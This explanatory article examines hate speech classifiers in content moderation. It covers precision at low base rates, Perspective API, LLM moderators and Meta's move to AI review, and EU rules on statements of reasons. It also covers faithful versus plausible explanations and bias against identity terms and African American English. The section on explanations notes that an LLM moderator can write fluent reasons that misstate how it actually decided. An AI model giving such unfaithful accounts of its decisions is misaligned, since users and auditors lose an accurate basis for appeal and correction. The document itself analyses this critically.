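# Hate speech detection in content moderation: what a classifier's explanations must show before it is trusted

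## What does a hate speech classifier decide, and what happens to the post?

Hate speech detection is the use of software to find posts that attack people for a characteristic such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Social media platforms use it in content moderation, the screening of what users publish against the platform's rules. The software is a classifier, a program that takes the text of a post and returns a label, or a number from which the platform derives a label. Platforms need classifiers because people cannot read every post. In the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, users of Twitter (now X) published about 375 million tweets and retweets. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label a sample of 540,000 tweets from that day. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were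 hateful, which amounts to roughly 225,000 hateful tweets a day in those languages.

### Where hate speech begins

The annotators in that study used Twitter's own policy to sort each tweet into one of three classes. A hateful tweet incites violence against a protected group or directly attacks it. An offensive tweet is abusive or profane but doesn't target such a group, and the hate speech policy permits it. Everything else is neutral. *HateDay*, an earlier paper by much the same team (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), gives "Venezuelans are useless" as an example of a hateful tweet and "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" as an example of one that is only offensive. Rudeness is therefore a poor guide to whether a tweet is hateful, since the second tweet is ruder in tone than the first but stays up.

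Which groups count as protected depends on the platform's or study's rules. The HateDay annotators included political groups, so they labeled "Greens are vermin" hateful, and hate made up 0.7% of tweets on average. The 2026 study followed Twitter's policy, which doesn't list political allegiance as a protected characteristic, and found a rate of 0.29%. The samples differ somewhat, but the definition probably explains much of the gap, since political attacks accounted for as much as 66% of the hate in HateDay's German sample.

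People who apply the same rule still classify posts differently. In HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts, three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified the label (their rationale). Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the three disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training portion. In 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test portion, none of the three chose "normal", and they disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

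Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels for these borderline posts, 58.2% had highlighted sets of words that overlapped by at least half, and some pairs had marked exactly the same words. Inattentive readers ought to mark different words, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of these disagreements. The annotators had the same evidence but different thresholds for calling a post hateful. HateXplain doesn't record who the annotators were, so Muhumuza and colleagues cannot tell whether the thresholds differ because of culture or personal quirks.

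Other work suggests that labels depend on who assigns them. In the two online studies behind *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), conservative participants tended to see less toxicity than others did in anti-Black posts, but more in posts written in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English common among Black Americans. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that labelling becomes harder when annotators must separate hostility to a group from criticism of a policy, which is the usual difficulty with posts about immigration.

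Most of this disagreement disappears before any classifier is trained on the data. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 whose makers settle disputes by simple majority and nine whose makers discard the disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a standard classifier on majority labels and found that it matched the label on about 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Some of that drop comes from the labels themselves, because a two-to-one vote is an unreliable standard to score a classifier against. More worryingly, the classifier's confidence still averaged 0.71 when it got a hate-or-offence case wrong, so a high score is weak evidence that a case is clear.

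### From text to score to sanction

Suppose a user posts "Venezuelans are useless" on a platform that uses an encoder classifier, the older of the two main kinds. The best-known encoder is BERT, a language model that converts each word into a list of numbers reflecting the words around it. A final layer, trained on labelled posts, turns those numbers into a single probability that the post is hateful, and the classifier produces no text. The platform chooses the threshold for flagging posts. If this post's probability is 0.84, the system flags it at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.90.

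Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives (hateful posts the system misses) but increases false positives (harmless posts it flags). No formula determines the right threshold, so someone at the platform has to decide how many harmless posts they are willing to flag to catch one more hateful post.

The platform decides separately what happens to a flagged post. Under its policy in 2022, Twitter could remove the tweet, reduce its visibility (often called demotion or downranking) or suspend the account. A platform can apply such a sanction automatically, or it can use the classifier's scores only to rank posts for human reviewers, who start with the highest-scoring posts and review as many as they have time for.

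Sites without their own classifier have been able to use Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that has given short texts a score between 0 and 1 since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times built it into its comment system. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and concluded that it was never fit for its central role in research.

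Perspective's main score measures toxicity, roughly rudeness likely to drive people out of a conversation, which includes a lot that is not hate speech. Its separate "identity attack" score is closer to a measure of hate speech. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that four in five comments with that score on a real site are toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers rescored one well-known collection of texts on a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. A site that kept the same threshold for years could therefore have ended up enforcing a different rule.

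Perspective is still running, but its last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to the closing notice on Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February.

The newer kind of system, the LLM moderator, is a large language model that receives the post and the policy in ordinary prose, and returns a verdict, often with written reasons. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Their instructions defined hate speech, listed forms of it such as threats and dehumanisation, excluded general profanity, and asked for a single digit, 1 for hate and 0 for anything else. GPT-5.1 found much of the hate but also flagged a great many tweets that were not hateful. A platform can change an LLM moderator's rule by editing a paragraph, whereas an encoder would need thousands of newly labelled posts. But when the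 model returns only a digit, as in this test, the platform has no threshold to adjust and can't rank posts for reviewers.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Many of the posts a classifier flags can be harmless, largely because hate speech is rare. In an invented example, 1% of 1,000,000 posts are hateful, and a classifier catches 90% of those and flags 2% of the harmless ones. Most people would call that a good classifier, but it flags 9,000 hateful posts and 19,800 harmless ones.

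| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 28,800 flags are right, about 31%. That share is the classifier's precision. The 90% is its recall, and the 2% is its false positive rate. If *p* is the proportion of posts that are hateful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

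precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 0.29% of posts are hateful, as measured on Twitter, rather than 1%, precision falls to about 12%. Precision is higher on research data. According to *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, 31% of the posts in English hate speech datasets are hateful, and at that rate 95% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. For 90% of its flags to be correct when 1% of posts are hateful, the classifier could flag only about one harmless post in a thousand.

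Tonneau and colleagues scored detection models on HateDay by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The models averaged 9.4% on the representative tweets, against 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on purpose-written test sentences. A platform can therefore learn very little from a benchmark score about what its reviewers will find in the queue.

Classifiers flag harmless posts partly because hate speech is rare, and partly because some harmless posts are hard to tell from hate speech. In the 2026 study, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% by hate score were offensive but not hateful. Others quoted hate without endorsing it, such as a HateDay tweet asking whether a certain political scientist was the one who had called Ukrainians "subhumans". The errors also affect some users more than others, since known triggers include dialect and naming a minority group.

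The same classifiers are much better at ranking posts. The highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of all hateful tweets, which makes human review feasible, though laborious. Tonneau and colleagues assumed that a reviewer can check 100 tweets an hour and that three people check each tweet. At that rate, reviewing the 28,800 flags in the invented example would take 108 eight-hour shifts.

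A platform can take down harmless posts and still leave most hate speech online. Five months after that day in September 2022, 80% of the hateful tweets were still up. The missing 20% overstates Twitter's removals, because the data do not separate them from deletions by users. Hateful tweets were barely more likely to be removed than other tweets. According to the study, staffing was more to blame than technology. With the number of moderators that Twitter later reported, the simulated review prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate.

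### Meta's change of reviewers in 2026

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, language models are taking over much of the human reviewers' work. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. By the summer, language models had already replaced roughly half of all human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta was aiming for more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

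The summaries disagree on when the first half went. The Decoder places it in 2025, while heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, working from the same report, gives no year. The coverage dates from 25 June 2026, according to the entries under OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns*. The first half of 2026 seems more likely, because as late as 19 March, Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described the new tools as something Meta had "recently started testing". Some use goes back further, since Meta was already saying in a report carried by radio station WYSU (2025) that language models were beginning to outperform people in select policy areas.

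Meta says that in tests since March its models have made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. These figures are relative, so they are hard to use without a baseline. If human reviewers get 10 of every 100 decisions wrong, for example, 13% fewer errors would mean the models get 8.7 wrong. The published summaries do not separate harmless posts removed from violations missed, and they give no separate result for hate speech. Meta's own account in March reported gains on scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but it also gave no figure for hate speech.

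The word "error" is also hard to interpret. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta compares its models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That seems a fair standard for a fake login page. But careful readers can disagree about whether the same words are hateful or only offensive, and in those cases an "error" may only be a disagreement with senior staff. The models also learned from reviewers' past decisions, so they may well have picked up the reviewers' threshold for hate speech as well as their skill.

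Some employees think the rollout is too fast. One told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that oversight has not kept up. heise also reports complaints about inadequate performance metrics. Meta rejects the criticism. It has said it switches to AI-first enforcement only where a model has consistently beaten the existing system in all its tests, and that users can still appeal.

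When the plan came out, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They saw a chance of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They also urged Meta to publish its test results. That request seems right, because outsiders cannot check the 13% against the employees' complaints until Meta releases error rates by policy and by type of mistake.

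### What a sound reason would be

An LLM moderator can write a fluent defence of every decision it makes. An encoder classifier can't write one, so researchers use other methods to identify the words that raised its score. Both the written defence and the identified words are explanations, meaning accounts of why the classifier gave a post its label. An explanation can be good in three different respects, and being good in one doesn't guarantee being good in the others.

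An explanation is *faithful* if it shows what actually caused the classifier's decision. Hartmann and colleagues recount that, in Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic purely because it names an identity. An explanation that highlighted "gay" would be faithful, but it would persuade hardly anyone that the sentence deserved its score, and no sensible policy would allow a post to be removed for that reason.

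An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, or if it matches the reasons that people give themselves. If a classifier flags "Venezuelans are useless" and the explanation highlights "useless", most readers would be satisfied. But if the same classifier also flags "Venezuelans are my neighbours", the nationality probably triggered both flags, and the convincing explanation was false. Tests of faithfulness work in a similar way, by changing the words and seeing whether the output changes.

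A *valid ground* is a reason that the platform's rule, or the law, accepts for acting on a post. "It calls the members of a party vermin" could be exactly the reason for the classifier's decision, and convincing to a reader, without being a valid ground. It is a ground for calling the post hateful under the definition behind HateDay, but not under Twitter's 2022 policy as the later study applied it. The HateXplain annotators who highlighted identical words but chose different labels had a similar disagreement. They agreed on what mattered in the post but not on whether it was enough to justify the label.

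## Why ask for a reason for each decision?

People who want a reason for every moderation decision usually make several claims at once. They say that users should be able to find out whether the platform judged their post rightly, that nobody can appeal a decision given without a reason, that reviewers and developers work better with reasons, and that the law requires them. Some of these claims call for a valid ground for the decision, and others call for a faithful account of the model.

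### Users and their appeals

An accuracy figure is little help in judging a single post. In the invented example of a million posts, 31% of the flags were right. Since most flags were mistakes, that figure gives the author of "Venezuelans are useless" as much reason to appeal as the author of "Venezuelans are my neighbours", though only the second author has a good case.

Someone who knows the rule can tell those two posts apart by reading them, without looking inside the classifier. So the weakness of averages is mainly a reason to have such a person check the classifier's decisions, and only indirectly a reason to ask for explanations.

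Appeals are a better reason to explain each decision. Suppose a platform removes the tweet asking whether a certain political scientist was the one who had called Ukrainians "subhumans", and tells its author only that it violated the terms of use. The author can't tell whether the problem is the quoted word or the remark about the political scientist, and can only insist that the decision is wrong. If the platform explains that the tweet describes a nationality as subhuman, the author can reply that the word was a quotation.

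The stated reason can be useful here even if it isn't faithful to how the classifier made its decision. Suppose the classifier actually reacted to the word "Ukrainians". The tweet's author rebuts the stated reason, a reviewer restores the tweet, and the author is satisfied. But the platform has learned nothing about its classifier, so the next person who writes about Ukrainians faces the same error. A user who complains of discrimination needs a faithful account of how the classifier decides, or at least a test result, because that is what the complaint is about.

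### Reviewers and developers

A reviewer who checks 100 tweets an hour has 36 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a sentence, so highlighting words saves little time. Reasons should help more with long videos and coded language. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes people using a juice box emoji to refer to Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A reviewer who didn't know the code might clear such a post, and a one-line reason could prevent that. A reason could also mislead the reviewer if a language model wrongly flagged an ordinary post as coded. Experiments with moderators are needed to determine which effect is larger.

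Developers look for shortcuts, meaning features that often appear with hate speech in the training data but don't make a post hateful. They can find some of these without explanations. For example, a developer who suspects that Perspective gives higher toxicity scores to sentences containing the word "gay" can check by scoring simple sentences that differ only in the group named. Explanations are more valuable when nobody suspects the shortcut. If a classifier had learned to react to the name of a football club, attributions (scores for how much each word contributed to the decision) might reveal it.

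A developer looking for shortcuts in the classifier needs faithful explanations, which show what the classifier actually relied on. A merely plausible explanation would highlight the insult and leave out the shortcut, which is worse than no explanation. But the developer can work from a sample of decisions, so this use doesn't justify explaining every decision to every user.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

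Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), hosting services must give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they restrict content as illegal or contrary to their terms (Council of the EU, 2022). Restrictions include removing or demoting a post, stopping payments and suspending an account. Services don't have to give reasons when the content is deceptive, high-volume and commercial, when they are acting on an authority's order under Article 9, or when they have no electronic contact details for the user.

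A statement of reasons must contain at least:

- the restriction, with its duration and territorial scope where relevant;
- the facts and circumstances relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the post or the platform found it on its own initiative;
- where applicable, the use of automated means in taking the decision, including whether they detected the post;
- the legal or contractual ground, with an explanation of why the post is illegal or incompatible with the terms on that ground;
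- the user's options for redress.

If a platform removed the post "Venezuelans are useless", it might tell the user that the removal applies throughout the EU and that software both found the post and made the decision. It would also say that the post breaks the rule against attacks on nationality because it calls Venezuelans useless, and explain how to complain. This notice would clearly state a valid ground for removal. But the platform could send the same notice if its classifier had reacted only to the word "Venezuelans". Article 17 requires the platform to disclose that it used automation, but doesn't expressly require it to explain how the model arrived at its score.

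The Article probably doesn't require the notice to identify which words the model relied on. A broader reading is possible because the platform must report the facts it "relied on", and if the model relied only on the nationality, a notice about the word "useless" misreports them. But Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, a commentary on the Act, gives a much more modest example of such facts, which is whether the decision followed a notification or the platform's own investigation. He also sees nothing in the Article to stop an automated system from issuing the statement. Article 17(4) requires information "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and in particular enough for the user to seek redress effectively, which a well-stated ground will usually provide.

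Some users may never receive a statement when a platform demotes their posts, even though the Act mentions demotion. Husovec reads the Act as requiring only a general disclosure to the public when a platform adjusts its recommendation system to rank violent content lower, without specific posts in mind. If the same applies to a hate speech score that feeds into ranking, a platform could use a classifier to reduce the reach of many posts without telling their authors.

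Article 20 requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after learning of a decision. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, "not solely on the basis of automated means", and give the user a reasoned answer. They can therefore fully automate the first decision, but not the decision on the complaint. A user who still disagrees can go to court or to a certified out-of-court body. That body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform must pay the body's fees if it decides in the user's favour.

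Article 15 requires platforms to report on their moderation at least once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. The largest platforms report every six months, according to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023). Article 15 doesn't require error rates by dialect or by the group a post mentions, so a platform can truthfully report a low overall error rate while over-flagging a minority. Ohnesorge (2025) argued in *Counting without accountability?*, on the blog of the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, that the reports fall short of true accountability for the moderation of illegal content.

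### What data protection law adds

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. If a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

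The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in a credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, which contradicted the assessment.

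The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". If the company's profiling differed from what it had told her, it had to explain how it reached the actual result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling like this, it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the outcome. Companies can't refuse simply by citing trade secrets. According to Data Protection Report's summary of the ruling, they must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

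The phrase "actually applied" is close to a legal demand for faithfulness. The Court's suggestion about changed data resembles the counterfactual pair, a test in which researchers give a classifier two posts that are identical except for one feature. A platform that explained a decision this way might have to admit that its classifier would have passed the same post about a different nationality.

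It is less clear how many users could demand such an answer. Losing one post probably isn't a "similarly significant" effect, but losing an account that provides someone's income might be. A platform could also argue that a human reviewer made the final decision. An earlier ruling, SCHUFA, weakens that defence. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where another company "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. By analogy, a forum that nearly always followed an outside service's toxicity score couldn't escape the rule by having a moderator click "confirm". Both cases concerned credit, so applying them to hate speech is an inference. The GDPR probably requires platforms to explain the mechanism in only a few moderation cases. The DSA covers far more of the posts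 that platforms restrict, but it mainly requires them to state the ground for the restriction.

### How specific are real statements of reasons?

Under Article 24(5) of the DSA, online platforms also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026, according to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026).

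In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million statements that the largest platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. Most of the text was generic. In the mandatory field for facts and circumstances, TikTok entered the same sentence in 98.5% of its statements, saying that it had acted on its own initiative. Facebook used one sentence for accounts and another for content, the second of which read "This content was determined to violate terms of use". For the contractual ground, Facebook always cited section 3.2 of its terms. A reader could not tell from these entries alone whether content had been removed for hate speech or for nudity.

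Other platforms were more informative. TikTok usually named a policy, and 8% of its statements about breaches of its terms cited hate speech. AliExpress told some sellers exactly what was wrong, for example that they had selected the wrong brand name.

Kaushal and colleagues also found that 99.8% of the statements relied on the platform's own terms and only 0.2% on the law. The 99.8% includes contractual grounds of every kind, even precise ones such as "Breaks our hate speech rule by calling a nationality useless", so it doesn't measure vagueness. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, come close to treating it as if it did when they describe it as the share of statements filed under a catch-all category.

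Ranucci and colleagues make a better point about the form that platforms fill in. One of its 17 categories is "other violation" of the provider's terms, which covers every breach of a platform's hate speech rule. A platform that picks this catch-all over "illegal or harmful speech" is therefore describing the breach accurately, and the form has no rule for choosing between the two. They also had a language model, GPT-4.1, sort passages from 447 policy documents into the categories, and the catch-all received 21.4% of the assignments, more than any other category. That is weak evidence, since a human annotator agreed with only about 30% of the model's assignments in a test sample.

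Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms and checked whether its free text explained why the item broke the rule, which is what an appellant would most want to know. Eighteen gave no such explanation, or 24 on a stricter reading. The only one that passed both readings concerned a browser extension that had requested two named permissions it didn't use. Another platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is tiny, 23 of the statements come from a single day, and a language model coded them before Brandes checked the results.

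The studies by Brandes and by Kaushal and colleagues examined database entries. The notices that users receive may contain more detail. For privacy reasons, the database excludes the moderated posts. It also omits redress options, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as relevant only to the recipient. The two studies are therefore good evidence that the public record is uninformative, but weaker evidence that the reasons given to users are equally uninformative.

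Platforms probably use much of the stock text because they have so many decisions to explain. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million statements from eight large social media platforms, found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. Newer EU rules harmonised the reporting, but *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) still found compliance problems at all eight platforms it examined.

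### Would audits protect people better?

Sceptics can take this record as proof that compulsory reasons turn into boilerplate. Brandes writes, "Requiring a field produces an entry, not an answer." LLM moderators could change that, because they can write a new paragraph about each post with little effort. But when specific text takes so little effort, it no longer shows that the platform considered the post carefully. The paragraph could also be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its decision.

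Individual reasons are also a poor way to detect unfairness between groups. Suppose a classifier flags 20 of 1,000 harmless posts in mainstream English and 60 of 1,000 in African American English. Each of the 80 authors could receive a detailed reason, and none of them could tell from it that one group's false positive rate is three times the other's. Even if every reason were valid, the platform could treat a group unfairly by punishing its violations and overlooking similar ones by others. An audit of outcomes that compares error rates across groups could reveal both problems.

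*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), from the US digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), cites the kind of figure an audit can produce. According to leaked Meta documents, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". It is unclear whether this means that 77% of the deletions were wrong or, far worse, that 77% of the nonviolent posts were deleted. Either would be alarming, and no user could have discovered it from their own notice.

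EFF's eight recommendations include regular bias audits, disclosure of when and how companies use automation, and appeals that human moderators decide promptly. They don't explicitly include an explanation of each decision, but EFF also urges companies to commit to the Santa Clara Principles, a civil society standard under which a platform should tell users which rule they broke.

Audits have weaknesses too. The auditor needs reliable labels for which posts are harmless and has to decide which groups to compare. An audit also doesn't restore anyone's post. Still, if a regulator could demand only one safeguard against over-flagging, an audit would be the better choice, because over-flagging is a difference in rates between groups.

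The Oversight Board has not yet taken a detailed position on language models. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (1 October 2026) announced research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board hopes users will get better explanations, and has invited comments on transparency, appeals and ways to audit the systems. It has had confidential early access to Meta's new system. The Board's earlier paper, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, called for continual evaluation of how automated systems perform for the users most at risk.

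Neither the Board's announcement nor EFF's post gives the share of hate speech appeals that succeed. Platforms could help show whether reasons make appeals more effective by publishing that share separately for users given a specific reason and users given stock text. A randomised comparison would be better, since platforms may explain the clearest cases most fully.

Detailed reasons could also help people evade the classifier. If a platform tells a user that deleting one word would have lowered a post's score from 0.84 to 0.62, below the threshold, the user knows exactly what to change. Naming the rule the post broke, such as the one against dehumanising a nationality, reveals little beyond the published policy. Determined users can find such changes anyway by reposting variants, though more slowly. The risk of evasion is therefore a stronger reason to withhold the classifier's mechanism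 than to withhold the ground for a decision. Platforms could show the mechanism to auditors in confidence, much as the Court of Justice requires companies to hand trade secrets to an authority or court.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models at all when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that such an explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, one could use the explanation in place of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are. Rudin recommends using a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. She argued that, contrary to common belief, such a model need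 not be less accurate, and cited work on predicting reoffending in which a few rules about age and criminal history did about as well as a proprietary tool.

The simplest interpretable classifier for hate speech gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up:

score = *b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ,

where *b* is a constant and each *w* is the weight of one word in the post. The platform flags the post if the total exceeds a threshold. The explanation is exact, because the weights are the whole calculation. If "Venezuelans" has a large positive weight, anyone can see the problem and correct it.

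But such a model ignores word order. "Venezuelans are not useless, you are" and "You are not useless, Venezuelans are" contain the same words, so they get the same score, although only the second attacks a nationality. This is the main reply to Rudin on hate speech. Her claim about accuracy was strongest for structured data, such as age or number of convictions, where each feature means something by itself. Much of a post's meaning depends on how its words combine, and a model that captures this is harder to interpret.

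In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg questioned the sharp division between interpretable and opaque models. They argued that researchers should treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to test. Because perfect faithfulness may be impossible, they also argued that researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. For example, a developer looking for shortcuts that a model has learned can tolerate some false leads, because each one is easy to check.

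Rudin's argument also has less force against direct tests of a model than against simplified copies of it. If replacing "Venezuelans" with "Norwegians" lowers a post's score from 0.84 to 0.30, that shows how the classifier itself behaves, however complicated it is. But the result covers only one post and one substitution, whereas the word weights explain every decision the simple model makes.

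## Whose harmless posts are flagged, and why?

Replacing "Venezuelans" with "Norwegians" in a post shows whether a classifier reacts to the name of a nationality, but not whether it reacts to the way some people write. The first reaction can lead it to over-flag posts about a group, and the second can lead it to over-flag posts by the group's members. A classifier that reacts to the word "gay" flags anyone who uses it, including a journalist reporting a court ruling. One that reacts to African American English (AAE) flags people who write in that dialect, even on everyday topics such as lunch. Because these errors have different causes, a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

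### How a group's name becomes evidence of abuse

An identity term is a word that names a social group and isn't abusive in itself, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, explained why an early Jigsaw classifier gave harmless sentences containing such words high toxicity scores. They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the same share holds for the training data, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing "gay" was toxic:

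P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

That is six times the overall rate. By the same calculation, about 19% of the comments containing "Muslim" were toxic, and about 6% of those containing "heterosexual".

Every label behind these figures could be correct, since plenty of people use "gay" as an insult. The classifier went wrong because its training data contained few harmless comments with the word, only about 270 judging by the percentages. The other words in "I am a gay man" probably don't change the score much, so the association with insults determines the result. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which would raise the score of a short harmless sentence further.

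Dixon and colleagues then tested this account by changing the training data. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly, matched for length, and tried the retrained classifier on made-up sentences about 51 identities. They measured how unevenly it treated these identities by summing |FPR − FPRₜ| over all the terms, where FPR is the overall false positive rate and FPRₜ is the rate for sentences containing term *t*. The total fell by 29%, and the classifier ranked ordinary comments about as well as before. Adding 4,620 random passages instead raised the total slightly. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused much of the error, though most of the unevenness remained.

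The damage depends on what a site does with the score. If it removes every comment above a threshold, people will struggle to discuss anything that involves the word "gay". But as Dixon and colleagues point out, a site that reviews all comments before publishing them, starting with the highest scores, would publish harmless comments containing "gay" sooner than other harmless comments.

### When a slur or a quotation is harmless

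A harmless post can resemble a hateful one in ways other than naming a group. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test posts, each clearly hateful or clearly harmless. They tested two versions of BERT and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, on these posts. One BERT was trained on 24,783 tweets collected by Thomas Davidson's team, and the other on 99,996 collected by Antigoni Founta's team. For Perspective, they used the identity attack score rather than the toxicity score.

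| Percentage of test posts misjudged | BERT (Davidson data) | BERT (Founta data) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention: "I live with two [group]" | 79 | 41 | 16 | 0 |
| Praise: "[group] are great" | 78 | 47 | 46 | 0 |
| Reclaimed slur | 60 | 67 | 72 | 81 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 73 | 67 | 84 | 20 |
| Negated hate: "No [group] deserves to die" | 87 | 88 | 96 | 4 |
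| Harmless swearing | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All hateful posts (missed) | 25 | 35 | 10 | 91 |

The two BERTs share an architecture, yet one flagged neutral mentions twice as often as the other, which suggests that the difference comes from their training data. Swearing caused almost no errors, probably because people swear harmlessly so often that the training posts contained many examples. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, caused errors in every model. SiftNinja flagged 81% of them but only half of the posts that used slurs hatefully.

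Perspective was the best of the four overall, but it flagged 84% of the posts that quoted hate to condemn it. If a platform acted on those scores, a user who quoted "[group] are scum" to object to it would risk the same sanction as the user who wrote it.

These percentages come from handwritten sentences, only 81 of which contain a reclaimed slur. They show that a weakness exists but don't measure how often it affects real users.

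Classifiers can also flag friendly insults that contain no slur. Linguists call trading such insults "mock impoliteness", and it helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, used Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets by prominent American drag queens. According to a review of this research by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

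That comparison is less damning than it sounds, because Perspective's toxicity score mostly measures rudeness, and white nationalists can write politely. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes later research in which classifiers misjudged tweets by non-binary users as toxic more often than other tweets.

### Why classifiers flagged African American English

In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave the AAE version a toxicity score of 95% and the other 6%. Neither sentence names a group, so identity terms can't explain the difference.

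Sap and colleagues looked for the cause in the labels of the Davidson and Founta tweets. Since neither dataset records the writers' dialect, they estimated it from vocabulary with a statistical model. Tweets that looked more like AAE were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in the Davidson data (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the Founta data (0.35). The correlations with the hate labels were much weaker, at −0.06 in the Davidson data and 0.14 in the Founta data.

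Classifiers trained on these tweets made the same association. The table compares their false positive rates on held-out tweets in AAE and in "white-aligned" English, the kind typical of white American users.

| Training data | Wrong label | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
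| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

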